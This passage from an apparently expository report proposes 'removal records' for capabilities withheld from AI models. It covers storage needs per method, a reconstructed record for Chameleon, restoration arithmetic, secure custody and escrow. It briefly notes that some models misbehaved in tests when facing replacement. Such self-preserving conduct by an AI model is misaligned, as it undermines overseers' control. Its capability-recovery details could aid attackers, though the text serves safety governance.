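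Version names are not reliable enough to identify the model in a removal record. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer models through an API. All nine used dated or numbered versions, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the company was serving the same model it had tested for safety. DeepSeek replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" several times without changing the name. A removal record that relied on such a name could soon refer to the wrong model.

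### Eleven fields

The fields below are a proposal, not an established practice. They combine what the existing formats offer with safeguards against problems seen in actual removals.

| Field | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| Capability, in testable terms | "Virology" is too vague to test. A named set of questions with a score limit lets someone check both the removal and the restoration. |
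| Reason | The developer can tell when the reason no longer applies, for instance because equivalent models are freely available. |
| Approver | Someone must have the authority to reverse the decision. Giving a role as well as a name keeps the entry useful after that person leaves. |
| Original and released files, with checksums | Staff can confirm that they have the right files. |
| Method and settings | Another engineer can repeat the removal on a later model, or work out what it changed. |
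| Data rules | Staff can find the withheld or forgotten material and tell it apart from what the model kept. |
| Numerical precision | Rounding can erase small changes, so a file saved in another format may behave differently. |
| Scores before and after | Without the earlier score, nobody can tell whether restoration was complete. |
| Known side effects | If users report a weakness later, the developer can check whether the removal caused it. |
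| Conditions for return | Criteria written in advance are harder to bend under commercial pressure. |
| Restoration steps, with the date of the last rehearsal | Instructions that nobody has tried often turn out to be incomplete. |

A *checksum* is a short code computed from a file's contents. The common algorithm SHA-256 produces 64 characters, and changing a single weight gives a completely different code. A matching checksum identifies a file more reliably than its name does, but nobody can rebuild a lost file from it. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) lists the exact revision of every model and dataset used, along with the size and SHA-256 code of each result file, but its published package omits the large weights. That works when the starting models are public. An unreleased original may exist nowhere else, so its developer has to store the file itself, preferably in two places.

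The record should describe the removal method as well as name it, because the names are ambiguous. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) point out in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* that "fine-tuning" can mean updating every weight, updating a few layers, or training a small add-on. They classify 48 techniques by six properties, including what changes, how long the change lasts and how much of the model it affects. A removal record could use the same terms. The taxonomy doesn't cover output filters and other controls outside the model, so the developer would have to describe those separately.

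The recorded settings should include any random values, because nobody can repeat an RMU removal exactly, for example, without its random vector. The record should be just as precise about the rules used to filter data. Microsoft's catalogue page for Stable Diffusion 2.1 gives two conflicting filter thresholds, so someone relying on it could not work out which pictures to put back.

### What to keep for each method

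The method of removal determines what the developer has to store.

| Method | What to keep | What restoration takes | What can be lost for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | The setting, the matching version of the software, and any separate parts the output needs | Changing the setting and testing the output | Usually nothing, if the weights are unchanged |
| Unlearning | The complete weights from just before the removal | Loading that file, then repeating any later updates | The exact original, if the developer kept only the released version |
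| Data filtering | The withheld data, the filter and its threshold, and the unfiltered model if one exists | Further training on the withheld data, or loading the unfiltered model | Withheld documents that have since disappeared from the web or that the developer may no longer use |
| Removable module | The module, the general weights it was trained with, and the software that joins them | Putting the module back and testing the whole model | The module, which the developer could replace only by training again |

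Afdideh and colleagues likewise write that the effort of undoing a change depends on where it was made. A developer can reverse a change to the output layer separately and can swap a module in or out, but needs the complete earlier file to undo changes spread throughout the layers.

Losing the original model after unlearning matters less if the developer only wants the capability back, since a little fine-tuning restores much of it. But the result is a new model whose other abilities and refusals may differ from the original's, so the old test results no longer apply.

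Filtering requires the developer to store the most data and gives the least certain result. The withheld documents may themselves be dangerous, and copyright or privacy law may require the developer to delete some of them. A developer that expects to want the capability back should therefore check before filtering that it will be allowed to keep the data long enough.

### A reconstructed record for Chameleon

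Meta has not published a removal record for Chameleon, whose image output it withheld in 2024. The entries below reconstruct one for the 7-billion-parameter model from public evidence.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Capability | Generates a picture of 512 by 512 pixels from a written prompt, scored with GenEval |
| Reason | Unspecified risks |
| Approver | Known only to Meta |
| Files | Original: the model just before the change, with its checksum (not public). Released: the version published on 18 June 2024, with its checksum |
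| Method and settings | Software that produces only text, and abnormal output weights for the image tokens, which Meta may have altered on purpose |
| Data rules | Probably none, since the model saw images throughout pretraining |
| Precision | bf16, or two bytes per number |
| Scores | Before: roughly 0.4 on GenEval, judging by Hu and colleagues' comparison. After: not published |
| Side effects | None reported |
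| Conditions for return | Never stated |
| Restoration | Copy back the original output weights, allow image tokens in the software, compare checksums and generate test pictures. Last rehearsal: known only to Meta |

A full copy of the model takes up about 14 gigabytes:

$$7{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 14 \text{ GB}$$

The 33.6 million output weights for image tokens take up far less:

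$$33{,}554{,}432 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 67{,}108{,}864 \text{ bytes} \approx 67 \text{ MB}$$

Adding the rows for the markers that open and close a picture would take another 16 kilobytes.

If Meta changed nothing except these rows, a 67 MB file would restore the weights exactly. But Meta also tuned the model for safety, and it hasn't disclosed whether it did so before or after changing the rows. If the tuning came afterwards, the original rows would go back into a network that had since changed. The full 14 GB copy avoids this uncertainty and still fits on an ordinary memory stick, so it makes sense to keep both. The copy should date from immediately before the removal, because restoring an earlier one would also undo any unrelated improvements the developer had made in between.

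The developer should save the original rows rather than the differences between the original and released values. Both take the same space at the same precision, but differences can introduce rounding errors. Suppose an original weight is 0.0123 and the removal replaced it with 0.5. The difference is about −0.4877. Neighbouring bf16 values of that magnitude are about 0.002 apart, so the difference is rounded to −0.4883 when saved. Adding it to 0.5 gives 0.0117, which is 5 percent too low. A developer that prefers differences, perhaps because they compress better, can reduce this error by saving them at higher precision.

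### Why an old file can stop working

A file that restores the released model exactly may fail on a later version of it. Let $w_o$ be the original weights, $w_r$ the released ones and $u$ a later update to the released model. Adding the saved difference to the updated model gives

$$(w_r + u) + (w_o - w_r) = w_o + u$$

The arithmetic is correct, but the developer trained $u$ to work with $w_r$, not with $w_o$. For example, suppose a network has two weights, 2 and 3, and outputs their product, 6. The removal lowers the first weight to 1, so the output falls to 3, and the difference file records that adding 1 restores the capability. Later, an update to the reduced model raises the second weight to 4, and the output becomes 4. Adding 1 to the first weight now produces 8, which neither the original nor the updated model produced. In a real network, billions of weights interact, and nobody has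 trained or tested the restored combination.

Chameleon's rows would have the same problem. If Meta updated the earlier layers to improve the model's text, the old rows would be applied to an internal state that had changed. An update that added tokens to the vocabulary could also move the image tokens to different positions. A program that didn't check for this would copy the old rows over those of the wrong tokens, which could damage the model's text without causing an error message.

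Restoration can still work after the model has been updated. Jin and colleagues put their removed experts back after a further round of unlearning had changed the rest of the model, and the biology score returned almost to its original level. A small update may do little harm, but only a test of the restored model can confirm that. A checksum can't, because the restored and updated model is a new file with no earlier copy to match.

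The test also has to cover safety, because restoring the old weights could bring back image output without suitable refusals, as happened with Anole. The developer should treat the restored model as a new release and repeat its safety tests.

Starting from the original weights and repeating the later updates on them may be more reliable. This takes more computing, and the developer needs the data and settings for every update since the removal. The updates may also work differently on a model that has the capability, so the developer still needs to test the result.

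Rehearsing the restoration at release, and after each major update, would reveal many of these problems early. Someone who didn't write the instructions should follow them on an isolated computer, compare the restored model's scores with the earlier ones, and note how long the process took and what was missing. They should then delete the restored copy, unless the developer has approved its use.

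### A guide to recovery

The main objection to keeping a removal record is that anyone who obtains it can use it to recover the capability. This risk is greater when the removal is harder for outsiders to reverse without the record. They can easily reverse a mask or most unlearning on published weights, so the record adds little in those cases. After data filtering, it could help an attacker a great deal, because the developer's archive would contain the hard-to-collect data, already sorted. With a removable module, the archived file is the missing part of the model.

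Results of recovery tests are sensitive too. If the developer tried 20 ways of restoring the capability and recorded how well each worked, an attacker who obtained the record could go straight to the best one.

This danger would exist even without a record. The same information would remain in old code, messages and backups, which are harder to protect because nobody has a list of them. A developer that never intends to restore a capability can reduce the risk much further by destroying the withheld data and the original weights. It would then need to record only what it removed and when it destroyed the files. However, it could no longer measure the effects of the removal by comparing the new model with the original, so it should finish its tests first.

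If restoration is a real possibility, the developer can divide the record into a public summary and a restricted technical part. The CycloneDX specification already lets a company do something similar by putting information about how it made a component in a separate document, linking to it from the main inventory, and controlling access to each independently. One reason Ecma gives for this separation is that manufacturing information is more sensitive.

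For a removal record, the division could look like this:

- **Public summary:** the capability, the reason, the general method, scores before and after, known side effects, conditions for return, the role of the person responsible, and the released file's checksum.
- **Restricted part:** the original weights or module, withheld data, exact settings, detailed results of recovery tests, and restoration steps.

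Some entries may have to move into or out of the public summary. For example, a detailed score could help an attacker choose among models, so the developer might publish only whether the model stayed below its limit. The summary would still need to be clear enough for users to decide whether the model suits their work.

The public checksum can also help users who get a copy of the model without its removal summary. Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on a model's use often disappear when people upload modified versions to hosting sites, and a removal summary could disappear in the same way. A user who finds the summary elsewhere can compare checksums to see whether it describes their copy. A mismatch doesn't prove that anyone has restored the capability, because compressing a model also changes its checksum.

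The developer could also publish a checksum of the restricted document. An auditor who later got access could then confirm that nobody had changed the document since the checksum was published. The developer would do better to keep the checksum of the original weights private, because someone buying stolen weights could use it to verify that they were genuine.

Inside the company, the restoration steps should be on a different system from the weights, and opening either should require two people. A security team that watches for large transfers might notice someone copying a frontier model's weights but miss a 67 MB restoration file, which is no bigger than many slide presentations.

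### If the developer closes

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) covers part of this problem. It commits the company to keeping the weights of all publicly released models, and of models used significantly inside the company after that date, "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company".

Anthropic's reasons for keeping model weights were that some models had misbehaved in tests when faced with replacement, that users and researchers value older models, and that models might have morally relevant preferences. Restoring removed capabilities was not the purpose. Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement and keep a report with the weights. The report covers the model's development, use and deployment, and any preferences it expresses about future models.

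The commitment doesn't mention training data, software, separate modules or removal records. A developer that followed it after unlearning a capability would have to keep the released model, which lacks the capability. It would have to keep the version from before the removal only if it had used that version significantly inside the company. A developer that filtered its training data would have to keep the released weights, but it could discard the withheld data without breaking the commitment, and would then be unable to restore what it removed.

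A developer can preserve a model without continuing to offer it. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to the number of models served. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Anthropic retired Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, and that it was the first model to go through the full deprecation process. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*, the company kept Opus 3 available as an exception and made no similar commitment for future models.

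Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, calls Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights a small and low-cost step, and discusses the problem that it lasts only as long as the company does. He suggests that Anthropic could commit to having others take over any weights that were not yet safe to release and hold them until they were safe. A removal record needs the same arrangement. Without one, a bankrupt developer's creditors might sell the restricted files to the highest bidder, or an administrator might delete them without knowing what they were.

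For an ordinary capability such as image generation, a university archive or a commercial *escrow* service could hold the restricted part. An escrow service keeps material for two parties and hands it over when agreed conditions are met. Dangerous capabilities need a holder with secure facilities and experts who can judge a request, such as a government institute that tests AI models. But that would give a government sole control of a capability that others consider too dangerous to have, and the government might want to use it.

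The developer could avoid relying on a single holder by encrypting the files and dividing the key among three organisations, so that any two can reconstruct it. A method published by the cryptographer Adi Shamir in 1979 does this with a straight line. If $k$ is the key, $a$ is a random number and $p$ is a large prime, holder number $x$ receives

$$y_x = k + a x \pmod p$$

Someone with one share learns nothing about the key, because every possible key fits some line through that point. Two shares determine the line, so the first two holders, for example, can calculate $k = 2y_1 - y_2 \pmod p$. A government institute, a university and an escrow service could each hold one share. None of them could open the files alone, but any two could do so together, even if the third share were lost.

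The agreement should state when the holders may restore the capability, when they must destroy the files, and who may receive the capability. It should also cover the software that runs the model, because the programs available when the holders decrypt the files may not be able to load them.
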